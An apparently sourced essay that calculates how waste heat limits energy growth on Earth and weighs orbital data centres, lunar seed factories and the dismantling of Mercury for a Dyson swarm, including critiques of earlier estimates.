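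Recent versions of the argument are about AI. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, expect heat to become the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades, ahead of data and capital, but they do not calculate when. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how long growth would take to reach a "Kelvin Limit" of 373 K, the boiling point of water at normal pressure. They find that it would take 1,000 years at 1 percent growth a year and 67 years at 15 percent.

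The 15 percent is the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity demand. Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to all the energy people use, although by their own figures AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. The 67 years are therefore a poor forecast for today's data centres and are more relevant to a world in which automated industry of every kind grows that fast. Nachtrieb and Smith also set the limit on power too high, since their numbers fit a starting temperature of about 255 K, which leaves out the greenhouse effect. With it included, about half as much power would heat the surface to 373 K.

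### Where the formula is too optimistic

Balbi and Lingam warn that their formula probably understates the warming because it treats Earth's reflectivity and greenhouse effect as fixed. A warmer planet has less ice to reflect sunlight and more water vapour to trap heat.

Carbon dioxide provides a way to check how much climate feedbacks matter. Doubling its concentration traps about 4 watts per square metre, the same as the waste heat from roughly 100 times today's power. The formula, which leaves out the feedbacks, gives a warming of 1.2 K for that amount of heat. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) reports that climate models that include them give around 3 K, with a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 K. If waste heat has a similar effect, Earth would warm by 6 K at about 200 times today's power instead of 500, and by 12 K at about 400 times. Each limit would then arrive 1.3 doublings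 sooner, or about 45 years at 2 percent growth.

Balbi and Lingam tested the formula against simulations of waste heat in the United States and western Europe in 2100 and found a smaller gap. The formula gave 0.36 K of warming, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. However, that test involved only 1.2 watts per square metre, and the gap widens as the planet gets hotter. With 20 percent more sunlight, the formula predicts a surface temperature of 301 K, while *Detectability of biosignatures in warm, water-rich atmospheres* (2024) reports 319 K from its own model and about 360 K from an earlier one. Models disagree about hot climates, but both of these predict much higher temperatures than the formula does.

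The formula fails altogether in very hot climates because it assumes that a warmer surface can always send more heat to space. Goldblatt and Watson explain why this is not true of a planet with an ocean. As the surface warms, the air fills with water vapour until it is opaque to most infrared light. Heat then escapes only from a layer high in the atmosphere, and that layer stays at the same temperature however hot the ground becomes. Published estimates of the most heat such an atmosphere can emit range from about 285 to 310 watts per square metre. Earth now absorbs about 240, so an extra 45 would reach the lowest estimate.

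Beyond the limit, Earth would enter a runaway greenhouse. The surface would keep heating until the oceans had evaporated, and would stabilise only at around 1,400 K, when it was hot enough to radiate at shorter wavelengths that pass through water vapour. Goldblatt and Watson think that carbon dioxide almost certainly cannot cause this, because it does not increase the amount of heat that Earth has to get rid of. Waste heat does, so industry could in principle cause a runaway greenhouse.

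Three-dimensional climate models place the danger at a similar level of heating. Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, found no stable climate once average sunlight rose from 341 to about 375 watts per square metre. With today's reflectivity, Earth would absorb about 24 more watts per square metre. Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet (2023), in *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM*, found the same threshold for an Earth with its continents and carbon dioxide, but they used a later version of the same model, so their result is not independent support.

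In the models that *Climate sensitivity to ozone* (2019) compares, a moist greenhouse begins at about 30 to 50 extra watts per square meter. Wolf, Shields and colleagues (2017) found in *Constraints on Climate and Habitability for Earth-like Exoplanets* that the change would be abrupt. Their simulated Earth has no stable climate between 315 and 330 K, so a small increase in heat near 315 K makes the temperature jump across that range.

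Together, these results suggest that Earth would enter a moist or runaway greenhouse at roughly 600 to 1,250 times today's power, which is nine to ten doublings instead of the twelve in the table.

The formula gives the temperature after the planet has settled, but the ocean delays the warming because water takes time to heat up. Suppose the heat goes into the top 50 metres of the sea, the depth Wolf and colleagues use, and Earth eventually warms by 3 K for every 4 watts per square metre. If power doubles every year, warming reaches 6 K after about nine and a half doublings, so the delay roughly cancels the feedbacks and "about a decade" remains a good estimate. If power doubles every month, it takes about twelve and a half doublings. Land heats up faster than the sea, so people would feel the worst of the warming sooner than these averages imply.

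### Could industry boil the oceans?

People who write about advanced AI sometimes speak of it "boiling the oceans". Literally doing so would take close to 4 × 10²⁷ joules: roughly 5 × 10²⁶ to heat the oceans' 1.4 × 10²¹ or so kilograms of water to 100 °C, and another 3 × 10²⁷ to turn it into steam. At today's rate of energy use, people would need about six million years to produce that much heat.

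Ordinary fuels could not power this growth. Nachtrieb and Smith list the world's remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium, which together hold about 6.4 × 10²³ joules, thousands of times less than it would need. These fuels would last two years at 10¹⁶ watts, which would warm Earth by 6 K according to the simple formula. To overheat Earth with fuel for long, industry would need fusion or a way to get much more energy out of nuclear fuel than today's reactors do.

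The sea contains enough fusion fuel to boil itself away. Each cubic metre of seawater holds 33 grams of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In the full reaction chain that Nachtrieb and Smith assume, six deuterium nuclei release 43.2 million electronvolts, or 694 billion joules per mole of deuterium. The deuterium in a litre of seawater could therefore boil away about 4,000 litres. All the deuterium in the world's seawater would release 1.58 × 10³¹ joules. The Sun gives off that much energy in less than half a day, so fuel on Earth cannot supply a builder who wants stellar amounts of power.

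Commercial fusion power does not exist yet, and most planned reactors would burn deuterium mixed with tritium because deuterium alone is harder to ignite. If engineers learn to run reactors on deuterium alone, the fuel will not run out soon enough to keep Earth from overheating. In Nachtrieb and Smith's model, at 15 percent growth, the deuterium lasts about 147 years, more than twice as long as the surface takes to reach 373 K.

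The oceans would not all boil away at 373 K. Water boils when the pressure of its vapour equals the pressure of the air above it, and Goldblatt and Watson note that evaporation adds gas to the atmosphere, which raises the pressure and so the boiling point. Some liquid ocean therefore remains until the surface reaches 647 K, above which liquid water and steam are no longer distinct. If the oceans evaporated completely, the vapour would press on the ground with 273 times today's air pressure. Chaverot and colleagues could not simulate complete evaporation because it takes so long, and they stopped after the equivalent of 10 to 15 metres of water had evaporated.

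A rough calculation of how long it would take at different levels of power assumes that the steamy atmosphere radiates 300 watts per square metre throughout and that the Sun keeps supplying 240. The first 60 watts per square metre of waste heat, about 3 × 10¹⁶ watts across the whole Earth, then escape to space, and only the power above that goes into the water.

| Power used on Earth (watts) | Multiple of today's | Time to evaporate the oceans |
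|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 500 | Never |
| 10¹⁷ | 5,000 | about 1,800 years |
| 10¹⁸ | 50,000 | about 130 years |
| 10¹⁹ | 500,000 | about 13 years |
| 10²⁰ | 5 million | about 15 months |

If power use doubled every year from today's level, the oceans would be gone after about 22 years, and the planet would have been deadly to people for more than a decade by then. At 2 percent growth, Earth would become deadly to people after about 315 years and lose its oceans after about 600. Wolf and colleagues estimate that a moist greenhouse at 355 K would take much longer, about a billion years, to lose an ocean to space. Boiling the oceans is thus physically possible for a civilization with deuterium fusion, but using that as the threshold for danger sets it thousands of times too high. Life on land would already be in serious trouble at 10¹⁶ watts, which could never boil the oceans.

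### Ways around the limit

Planners could offset waste heat by making Earth absorb less sunlight. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the upper atmosphere and shades in space, and Goldblatt and Watson describe one design for a shade in detail. Millions of small craft between Earth and the Sun would block 1.8 percent of the Sun's light. Earth would absorb about 4 watts per square metre less, enough to cancel the waste heat from 100 times today's power use. Each craft might last only decades, so the craft would need constant replacement.

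To cancel the 20 watts per square metre that bring 6 K of warming, the shade would have to block almost 9 percent of sunlight. Earth would heat up quickly if the shade failed while industry kept running, and would risk freezing over if industry stopped while the shade stayed in place. Even blocking all sunlight would make room for only 238 watts of waste heat per square metre, about 6,000 times today's level. That is three and a half doublings beyond the level at which the simple formula gives 6 K of warming. With all sunlight blocked, outdoor plants would need artificial light to grow.

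Industry could also radiate the heat away from very hot surfaces. A radiator at 700 K gives off about 14,000 watts per square metre, 35 times as much as the ground does today. Its radiation is strongest at a wavelength near 4 micrometres, where water vapour absorbs weakly. If the air absorbed none of this radiation, radiators covering an area roughly the size of Chile could shed 10¹⁶ watts.

Most waste heat is lukewarm and would have to be pumped up to the temperature of a hot radiator. Moving one joule from a factory at 300 K to a radiator at 700 K takes at least 1.3 joules of work, and the radiator must then emit all 2.3 joules. If the air and clouds absorb more than about 43 percent of that radiation, Earth ends up hotter than it would have been without the radiator. Heat that is already hot, such as the exhaust of a power station, needs no pumping, but releasing it at 700 K lowers the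 station's efficiency. Hot radiators may be worth building for particular plants, especially in dry regions with little cloud. Even a system that kept 90 percent of the heat out of the climate would allow just over three more doublings of industrial heat output.

The remaining option on Earth is to cap energy use. Mullan and Haqq-Misra plot a curve in which energy use levels off at 6.3 × 10¹³ watts, about three times today's, and direct heating never becomes important. They chose that ceiling arbitrarily, and a higher one would also be safe. At 25 times today's power, waste heat would be 1 watt per square metre and would cause about 0.75 K of warming with feedbacks, less than greenhouse gases have already caused. The cap would apply only to power used on Earth, so industry could keep growing in space.

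## Can industry leave Earth before the heat does harm?

Earth can lose heat only through its surface, which doesn't grow with industry. A machine in space carries its own radiator, so builders can double the radiator's area when they double the power. At a few hundred times today's power use, waste heat would start to ruin Earth's climate, so the obvious place for further growth is space.

Moving industry into space protects Earth from its heat only if satellites don't beam the power they collect down to Earth. Computing is a good candidate for the move because a data centre needs to send back only information, which takes very little energy to transmit.

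Distance also matters, because a radiator a few hundred kilometres up sends about a quarter of its heat towards Earth. The effect is trivial for any fleet now planned, but 10¹⁶ watts of industry in low orbit would heat Earth by about 5 watts per square metre, slightly more than a doubling of carbon dioxide does. At the Moon's distance, the share that reaches Earth drops to about one part in 15,000.

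### Cooling in a vacuum

On the ground, air and water carry heat away from machines. In a vacuum, a machine can lose heat only by radiating it, and critics often call this a fatal obstacle to industry in orbit. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) works through the numbers and finds the problem manageable. For a flat panel that radiates from both faces, the heat it can shed per square metre is

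P = 2εσT⁴ − αS − αF(AS + σT_E⁴).

The first term on the right is the panel's own radiation, where ε is how well it emits infrared. The second is direct sunlight on one face, of which the panel absorbs a share α. The last is reflected sunlight and infrared from Earth, which has reflectivity A and radiates like a body at T_E = 253 K. F is the share of the panel's view that Earth fills, about 0.25 in low orbit.

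A standard white paint has ε = 0.92 and α = 0.09. At room temperature (20 °C), the panel emits 770 watts per square metre and absorbs 137, so each square metre can shed 633 watts of heat from the machines. Shedding a megawatt would take about 1,600 square metres.

This is slightly too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the paint absorbs only 9 percent of Earth's infrared, and a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. With that corrected, and with both faces in view of Earth, the panel sheds about 520 watts per square metre, so shedding a megawatt takes 1,900 square metres, about a quarter of a football pitch. Solar cells that turn 20 percent of sunlight into electricity would need about 3,700 square metres to supply the same megawatt. The radiator is therefore about half the size of the solar array, and a builder who can make enough of one can probably make enough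 of the other.

Hotter radiators can be smaller, because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. Raising the temperature from 350 to 385 K shrinks the ideal area by a factor of 1.46, according to *Orbital Data Centers* (2026). But today's chips limit how hot radiators can run. They slow down at around 83 to 85 °C, so Forethought expects coolant no hotter than 40 to 60 °C. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes sandwiching the chips between the solar cells and the radiator in one thin panel, so every added panel has its own cooling.

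Weight is a bigger problem than area. The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so shedding a megawatt would take 77 tons of radiators. Forethought estimates 175 to 360 watts per kilogram for carbon-fibre panels, or three to six tons per megawatt. NASA has tested similar materials on the ground, but nobody has flown such radiators at the size a data centre would need.

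### The plans of 2025 and 2026

The companies planning orbital data centres want cheap, steady power and to avoid the queues for grid connections. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, and a Chinese constellation of 12 satellites has already run an AI model in orbit. Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 data-centre satellites, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026).

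The largest plan belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the company's request for up to a million data-centre satellites, called Starmind. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040.

Each satellite should supply 120 kilowatts of computing, according to SpaceQ's *Scaling its orbital data centre*, so a million would supply 120 gigawatts. SpaceX's long-term goal is to add 100 gigawatts every year. That would require launching about a million tons of cargo a year on thousands of flights, according to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. The whole world launched about 2,600 tons in 2025.

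Musk's plans for the Moon go further. Manufacturing Digital's *Manufacturing on the Moon* quotes a goal of 500 to 1,000 terawatts of new AI satellites a year. Lunar factories would build the satellites, and a mass driver, which is an electromagnetic track, would launch them into space without rockets.

| Plan or level | Power | Compared with world energy use |
|---|---|---|
| One million Starmind satellites | 120 gigawatts | 0.6 percent |
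| SpaceX's goal for launches from Earth | 100 gigawatts added a year | 0.5 percent |
| Musk's goal for lunar factories | 500 to 1,000 terawatts added a year | 26 to 53 times |
| Waste heat that warms Earth by 6 K (simple formula) | 10,000 terawatts | about 500 times |

Launching 100 gigawatts of satellites a year would move little industry off Earth. Satellites in low orbit last about five years, so the fleet would level off at around 500 gigawatts, less than 3 percent of the power people use now. Musk's lunar goal would put 10,000 terawatts in space within 10 to 20 years if the satellites lasted that long.

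None of this is close to happening. The rockets would be Starships, SpaceX's large reusable model. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) reports that Starship had reached orbit only twice by 1 December 2026. Regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, which Forethought estimates could carry roughly half a gigawatt. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most, though he used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned the FCC in the case. SpaceX has warned investors that its plans for orbit and the Moon rely on unproven technologies and may never make money (Reuters, *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, 2026).

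The weight target looks especially hard to meet. SpaceX assumes 100 kilowatts per ton, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt for the entire satellite. The lightest solar array and radiator that Forethought considers together weigh about 11 kilograms per kilowatt without any chips, although that includes spare solar cells to make up for ageing.

The cost of orbital data centres depends mostly on launch prices. Forethought estimates that they would cost as much as those on the ground if launches cost about $100 per kilogram, compared with $1,500 today, and that each Starship would have to fly about ten times to reach that price. Broken chips are another large cost, since nobody could replace them and a fleet might lose 9 percent of its computing power each year. If AI does not transform the economy first, Forethought expects orbit to hold little of the world's computing before 2030 but possibly most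 of the new capacity built in the 2030s. For a planner who cared only about speed, the price would matter less than how many tons could be launched each year.

### What mass launches would do to the air

The heat from launches is small. Each Starship launch burns about 4,500 tons of propellant, including roughly 1,000 tons of methane, and releases about 5 × 10¹³ joules. Lifting a million tons a year in loads of 100 tons would take 10,000 launches. Over the year, they would release heat at an average rate of 16 gigawatts, less than a thousandth of world energy use. If the satellites met SpaceX's weight target, they would take about two months to collect as much energy as their launch released.

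The exhaust matters much sooner. A typical rocket burns two thirds of its propellant above the tropopause, the top of the weather layer, according to *Space Sustainability* (2026). No rain falls from that height to wash out soot, so the particles stay up for years, absorbing sunlight and warming the surrounding air. Ten thousand Starship launches would also leave roughly 13 million tons of water vapour above the tropopause each year, about a tenth of what the Hunga Tonga volcano injected in 2022.

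*Space Sustainability* cites a 2013 estimate that launches reduce ozone by less than 0.1 percent. That doesn't show that launching a million tons a year would be safe, since this is more than 4,000 times what the world launched in 2012. Multiplying the old estimate by 4,000 wouldn't give the ozone loss either, because many older rockets burned solid fuel that releases chlorine. Starship burns methane instead, which makes less soot than most rocket fuels. Forethought considers the soot negligible at today's launch rates but possibly significant at thousands of Starship launches a year.

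Satellites pollute the air again when they re-enter the atmosphere. *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (2025) uses a figure of 0.4 kilograms of nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone, for every kilogram that re-enters. At that rate, a million tons of satellites re-entering each year would produce 400,000 tons of nitrogen oxides. The returning Starships would add more, because they also heat the air enough for nitrogen and oxygen to combine.

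The satellites' aluminium burns to fine particles of aluminium oxide. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes a simulation in which 10,000 tons of these particles a year changed the upper atmosphere enough to weaken the springtime ozone hole. SpaceX hopes to launch 100 to 1,000 times that mass, though the ratio for aluminium oxide would be lower because not all of a satellite turns into it. Nobody has shown what so much metal would do. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of data centres would produce 30 to 70 times as much aluminium oxide as the satellite networks planned so far, with possible effects on ozone, temperature and the winds around the poles.

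The evidence on all of these effects is thin, but it suggests that pollution from re-entry could become a serious problem before the heat of launches does. The pollution could reach that point at around a million tons a year, whereas it would take billions of launches a year to warm Earth by 6 K. Operators could avoid most of the re-entry pollution by parking dead satellites in higher orbits, though this would take extra propellant. The FCC considered none of this when it licensed Starmind, because it ruled that environmental effects were outside its jurisdiction.

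### Ship everything, or send a seed?

At SpaceX's target weight, 10¹⁶ watts of satellites would weigh 100 billion tons. Musk's highest goal for launches from Earth is 10 million tons a year, according to *'Pure insanity'* (Gerut, 2026). At that rate, launching the satellites would take 10,000 years. Finishing in ten years would take about three launches every second. These would burn around 35 times as much methane as the world's gas fields now produce and add about seven times today's carbon dioxide emissions, unless industry made the fuel from air and water. The factories that built the satellites would also stay on Earth, and so would their waste heat.

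The other route is to land a small self-copying factory somewhere off Earth and let it grow. A 100-ton seed like the one NASA sketched in 1980 would need 30 doublings to reach 100 billion tons, or 30 years at one doubling a year. This would require only a few launches from Earth.

That depends on the factory making nearly all its own parts. If it had to import even 1 percent of the final mass, Earth would have to send a billion tons, which would take a century at 10 million tons a year. SpaceX's lunar plan combines the two routes. Its factories would make the solar arrays and radiators from lunar soil, but the chips would come from Earth, at least at first.

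The builder also has to choose where to put the seed:

- The Moon is a few days away, and a radio signal gets there and back in under three seconds, so people or AI systems on Earth could run the machines remotely. Launching from it takes about 20 times less energy than launching from Earth, as Gerut reports. A satellite that produced 100 watts per kilogram could repay the energy of an ideal mass driver in about eight hours. However, lunar dust is abrasive, and the two-week nights would require nuclear power or a great deal of storage.
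- An asteroid has so little gravity that launching from it costs almost nothing. Trips take months or years, though, and signals can take many minutes, so the factory would have to work with little help.
- Mercury gets nearly seven times as much sunlight per square metre as Earth does and has a planet's worth of metal. It is also harder to reach than the Moon, and a lot would depend on the first machines working without repairs.

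Shipping everything from Earth puts a burden on its air and climate that all three sites avoid, and it is also slower for very large projects.

### Why a builder in a hurry might start on Earth

A small seed like NASA's would need 21 to 25 doublings to use as much power as industry on Earth does now, which would take more than two decades even if it doubled every year. Industry on Earth also has the advantage of chip plants, rich ores, air, water and billions of workers.

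Suppose that industry doubles once a year on both Earth and the Moon, and that launch capacity grows with Earth's industry. A builder can land a seed now, or wait a year and land one twice as large. By then the first seed would have doubled to the same size, so waiting causes no delay. Waiting is quicker if industry on Earth doubles faster than the seed would, which seems likely early on because lunar machines would have to cope with dust, long nights and missing parts. Metzger and colleagues allow 20 years before their lunar industry can grow without help.

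Nine doublings, for example, would bring industry on Earth to about 500 times today's power. In the same nine years, a 100-ton seed on the Moon would grow to about 51,000 tons. If Earth's launch capacity had grown in step with its industry, it would by then be 1.3 million tons a year. Even if only a fifth of that could reach the Moon, Earth could land 51,000 tons there in little more than two months. The builder would probably still send some early seeds, because they are cheap and would show what fails on the Moon.

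Industry could also leave Earth much earlier. After five doublings, Earth would use 32 times today's power, and its waste heat would eventually cause about 1 K of warming with climate feedbacks included. Industry could then launch about 83,000 tons a year, enough for hundreds of seeds the size of NASA's even if most of that mass were fuel for the trip. Further growth on Earth would save time only if lunar factories could not yet double as fast as those on Earth. In that case, a builder who cared only about speed would have a reason to keep growing on Earth towards the level that brings 6 K of warming.

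## How fast could Mercury be turned into a Dyson swarm?

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that automated machines could take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn half of it into a Dyson swarm. Each new collector would supply power to launch more collectors, so the work would speed up. Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres*, expected construction to take much longer than 1,000 years, and noted for comparison that cathedrals and the Great Wall of China took 100 to 1,000 years.

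The 31-year figure follows from the plan's assumptions, but the plan leaves out waste heat, which would make dismantling the whole planet take centuries or more. A much lighter swarm might still be possible within one or two decades.

### The plan

Mercury has weak gravity for a planet. Its binding energy is 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in 79 minutes. It has no air to slow launched cargo, and about 70 percent of it is metal. A swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun also needs less than a sixth of the area of one at Earth's distance.

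Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

- The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch to Mercury as usable power.
- Work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
- A tenth of the power launches material into space, for example with mass drivers. The rest goes into processing the material or is lost.
- It takes five years to turn launched material into collectors and move them into the right orbits.
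- Half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors.

A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres. Spreading half of Mercury's mass over that area would give 3.92 kilograms per square metre, about the same as an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine large mirrors made of a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of stiffer struts. The mirrors would focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells.

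Most of Mercury's iron is deep inside the planet. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) reports that the crust is only 1 percent iron, compared with 10 percent magnesium and 7 percent aluminium. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that the first collectors may have to contain less iron than later ones.

On these assumptions, they find that Mercury would be completely dismantled in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years.

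### Where the 31 years come from

A short calculation gives nearly the same answer. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre. Each square metre of collector delivers 3,000 watts, of which 300 go to launching material. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules, so lifting the 3.92 kilograms needed for another square metre takes 35 million joules. At 300 watts, the collector supplies that in 1.4 days, or in 2.7 days if the builder also has to lift an equal mass of waste rock.

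Collectors quickly gather as much energy as it took to launch them, so the five-year processing delay is what limits the swarm's growth. During that delay, each working square metre of collector can launch the material for more than 1,300 others. The swarm has to grow by a factor of 4.2 × 10¹⁶, which takes about six of these five-year rounds.

The growth formula for factories with a construction delay, g = r e^(−gL), also applies here. Each collector launches enough material for r = 269 others a year, and the delay L is five years. The growth rate g is therefore 1.1 per year, so capacity doubles every seven or eight months. At that rate, all the usable material has left Mercury after 31.5 years, 99 percent of it in the final four. Lifting the waste rock as well would raise the total to about 36 years.

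However, when Mercury is gone, everything launched in the last five years is still being processed, and only about 0.3 percent of the collectors are working. Even on the fastest schedule, the full swarm takes another five years.

| Processing delay | Capacity doubles every | Mercury dismantled after | Full swarm working after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7.6 months | 31.5 years | 36.5 years |
| 1 year | 2 months | 8.6 years | 9.6 years |
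| 1 month | 9 days | 16 months | 17 months |

Cutting the delay from five years to one saves more than 20 years, while starting with a first array of 100 square kilometres instead of one would save only about four. Armstrong and Sandberg's claim that the details matter little as long as the feedback loop works is therefore true of the first array's size but not of the delay.

The science video channel Kurzgesagt gives a rougher version of the same estimate in its source notes, with about 60 doublings over a decade if collectors take a month to build. At one doubling a month, the growth would take only five years, so a decade allows another five for setbacks. The table gives an even shorter time for a one-month delay because each collector can launch many others within the month.

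All these estimates account for energy but leave out most of the machinery. They assume that Mercury always has enough mines and mass drivers to use the power that arrives. Once half the usable material was gone, mass drivers would have to launch about 50 kilograms per second from every square metre of the planet. The mines and mass drivers would have to multiply as fast as the collectors.

If machines were the bottleneck, the work could take longer. A 100-ton seed factory that doubled once a year would need about 60 years to reach the mass of the finished swarm. If its machines could process 1,000 times their own weight each year, the factory could stop growing ten doublings earlier, which would save only ten years. In an online discussion of the plan, Sandberg said that deciding how many of each machine to build at each moment worried him more than energy or waste heat.

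### The dispute over concentrated sunlight

In the same discussion, a critic argued that the plan breaks the second law of thermodynamics. Mirrors and lenses cannot make sunlight more intense than it is at the Sun's surface. If they could, they could make an object hotter than the Sun, and an engine running between the two could produce work forever. The critic calculated that mirrors could concentrate at most 10¹⁵ watts on Mercury, a billion times less than the plan requires.

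The principle is correct, but the number is wrong. The limit is the Sun's output multiplied by the square of the ratio between Mercury's radius and the Sun's:

P = 3.8 × 10²⁶ W × (1/285)² ≈ 4.7 × 10²¹ W.

The critic used a ratio of one to half a million instead of one to 285. Even so, the plan's final power, roughly 4 × 10²³ watts, is about 100 times the corrected limit, so the plan would fail if the builder had only mirrors.

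Sandberg answered that he and Armstrong had not assumed mirrors for this step. The collectors would turn sunlight into electricity and beam it to Mercury, perhaps as microwaves that antennas on the ground turn back into electricity. The mirrors mentioned in the 2013 text, which probably caused the confusion, focus light on an engine, and the engine's output travels to Mercury.

This answers the objection because an engine that takes heat from a hot source and gives some of it up to cold space can do work, and work can heat a small object to any temperature. In the plan, two thirds of the energy becomes waste heat before it can do work on Mercury, and the collectors can radiate most of that heat into space. Laser laboratories on Earth already heat small targets far above the temperature of the Sun's surface, and they could run on solar power. The critic replied that the second law of thermodynamics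 covers every method of concentrating power, but did not account for the heat given up along the way.

### Mercury can't cool itself fast enough

The same critic and several others also asked what would happen to the machines on the ground, which is a much harder question for the plan. Some of the power that reaches Mercury turns into heat there. The planet can radiate no more than σT⁴ from each square metre of its surface. If every joule of lifting releases h joules of heat on the ground, the time to dismantle Mercury is at least

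t = hE / (4πR²σT⁴),

where E is the binding energy, R is Mercury's radius of 2,440 kilometres and T is the highest surface temperature the machines can stand.

The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* works this out for h = 1, meaning one joule of heat per joule of lift. With the same assumption, the formula gives:

| Surface temperature | Condition of the surface | Heat Mercury can shed (watts) | Time to dismantle Mercury |
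|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Rock and iron are solid | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 13,000 years |
| 2,000 K | Rock and iron are melting | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ | 840 years |
| 4,000 K | Even the most heat-resistant materials melt | 1.1 × 10²¹ | about 50 years |

These times are too short for two reasons. As Mercury shrinks, it has less surface from which to shed heat. For a planet of uniform density, this multiplies the time by 5/3, so dismantling at 2,000 K would take 1,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg also assume that only a tenth of the power goes into lifting. If the other nine tenths turned into heat on Mercury, that would multiply the times by a further nine.

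The blog post also calculates that Mercury would have to reach 97,000 K to radiate the Sun's entire output. The plan never sends Mercury that much power, because so little of the swarm is working before the planet is gone. Even so, when half of the usable material has left, lifting would heat the surface to about 9,000 K if it released one joule of heat per joule of lift. That is hotter than the Sun's surface, which is at about 5,800 K.

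On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, a temperature limit of 2,000 K would stop the growth after about 25 years, with more than 99.8 percent of the planet still in place. They discuss how to cool Mercury's hot core but don't include the heat that the work would produce. Their estimate of 31 years is therefore not credible for dismantling the whole planet with machines on its surface.

### Ways to reduce the heat

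Armstrong and Sandberg based their plan on an unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury, who had estimated that dismantling Mercury would take just 11 days. In *SPACE* (Bradbury, 1999), a message to a mailing list, he defended that figure against Eugene Leitl, who pointed out that Mercury is already very hot for machines. Leitl wasn't convinced, and two days later, in *Planetary Dismantlement* (Bradbury, 1999), Bradbury suggested beaming the power down as single-colour laser light, which solar cells can convert much more efficiently than sunlight.

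Bradbury also proposed putting radiators on tall towers. A shell of radiators ten times as wide as Mercury would have 100 times its surface area, so it would cut the time at 1,000 K from 13,000 years to about 130. The builder would have to hold the shell up against Mercury's gravity and pump heat through it, and nobody has designed such a structure in detail.

Refining the material in orbit is easier, and Armstrong and Sandberg describe a mine that launches material to a factory there. The only heat released on Mercury would then come from receiving power and launching cargo. If the antennas and the mass drivers are each 90 percent efficient, each joule delivered to the cargo releases 0.23 joules of heat on the ground, and the time needed at 2,000 K falls from 840 years to about 200. At 99 percent each, it falls to 17 years. But equipment that efficient would probably have to be cool, because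 the superconductors that could make a mass driver nearly perfect work only far below room temperature. At 1,000 K, 99 percent efficiency gives about 270 years.

A builder could also collect material with a heavy metal scoop on a fast, low orbit. In the scheme the blog post describes, machines on the ground toss rock a few hundred metres up, and the scoop catches it while passing. The impact heats the scoop, which can then cool in space. The post estimates that this would be about 50 percent efficient. Each kilogram caught at Mercury's escape speed releases around 9 million joules, several times what it takes to melt a kilogram of iron, so the scoop would have to be much heavier than its load. The post doesn't specify how large the scoop would have to be to survive or how soon it could make another pass.

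Storing the heat inside Mercury doesn't help much. Warming the entire planet by 1,000 K would absorb less than a tenth of the energy needed to take it apart, and rock conducts heat so slowly that most of it would stay near the surface.

The builder could also boil Mercury away, so that machines would no longer have to work on the ground. At 97,000 K, the average iron atom would move faster than Mercury's escape speed. But heating the planet that much would take the output of an almost complete swarm, and the builder would still have to catch the vapour.

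Smaller bodies could be dismantled much faster. For bodies of the same density, binding energy grows with the fifth power of the radius, but the surface area that radiates heat grows only with the square, so the dismantling time grows with the cube. At 1,000 K and with one joule of heat per joule of lift, dismantling Ceres, the largest asteroid at about 940 kilometres across, would take 15 years, compared with 13,000 for Mercury. A builder could also work on many asteroids at once. Asteroids get less sunlight than Mercury, but collectors near the Sun could beam power to them. The main drawback is that the whole asteroid belt has less than 1 percent of Mercury's mass, which is enough only if the collectors are thin.

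### Thinner collectors

Using less material is the most effective way to deal with the heat. Removing a small fraction α of a uniform planet takes about

(5/3) α E

joules, where E is again the binding energy. The factor of 5/3 arises because the outer layers are the hardest to lift, with the whole planet still pulling on them.

Suppose the full swarm weighs 10²¹ kilograms, or 0.3 percent of Mercury's mass. Lifting it takes 9 × 10²⁷ joules. If each joule used for lifting also produces one joule of waste heat, Mercury could radiate that heat away in about four years at 2,000 K or 68 years at 1,000 K. If the antennas and mass drivers are each 90 percent efficient, the times fall to one year and 16 years.

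Such a swarm has 24 grams of material per square metre, about 165 times less than Armstrong and Sandberg's. If it were all iron, it would be three thousandths of a millimetre thick. According to *Slysh haloes* (2026), the membranes of today's solar sails, which use the pressure of sunlight to push a spacecraft, weigh 1 to 10 grams per square metre. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) gives a lower limit of about 0.8 grams per square metre. Sunlight would push anything lighter outwards more strongly than the Sun's gravity pulled it in. A full swarm at that limit would weigh 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms at Earth's distance from the Sun, and about 3 × 10¹⁹ kilograms at Mercury's.

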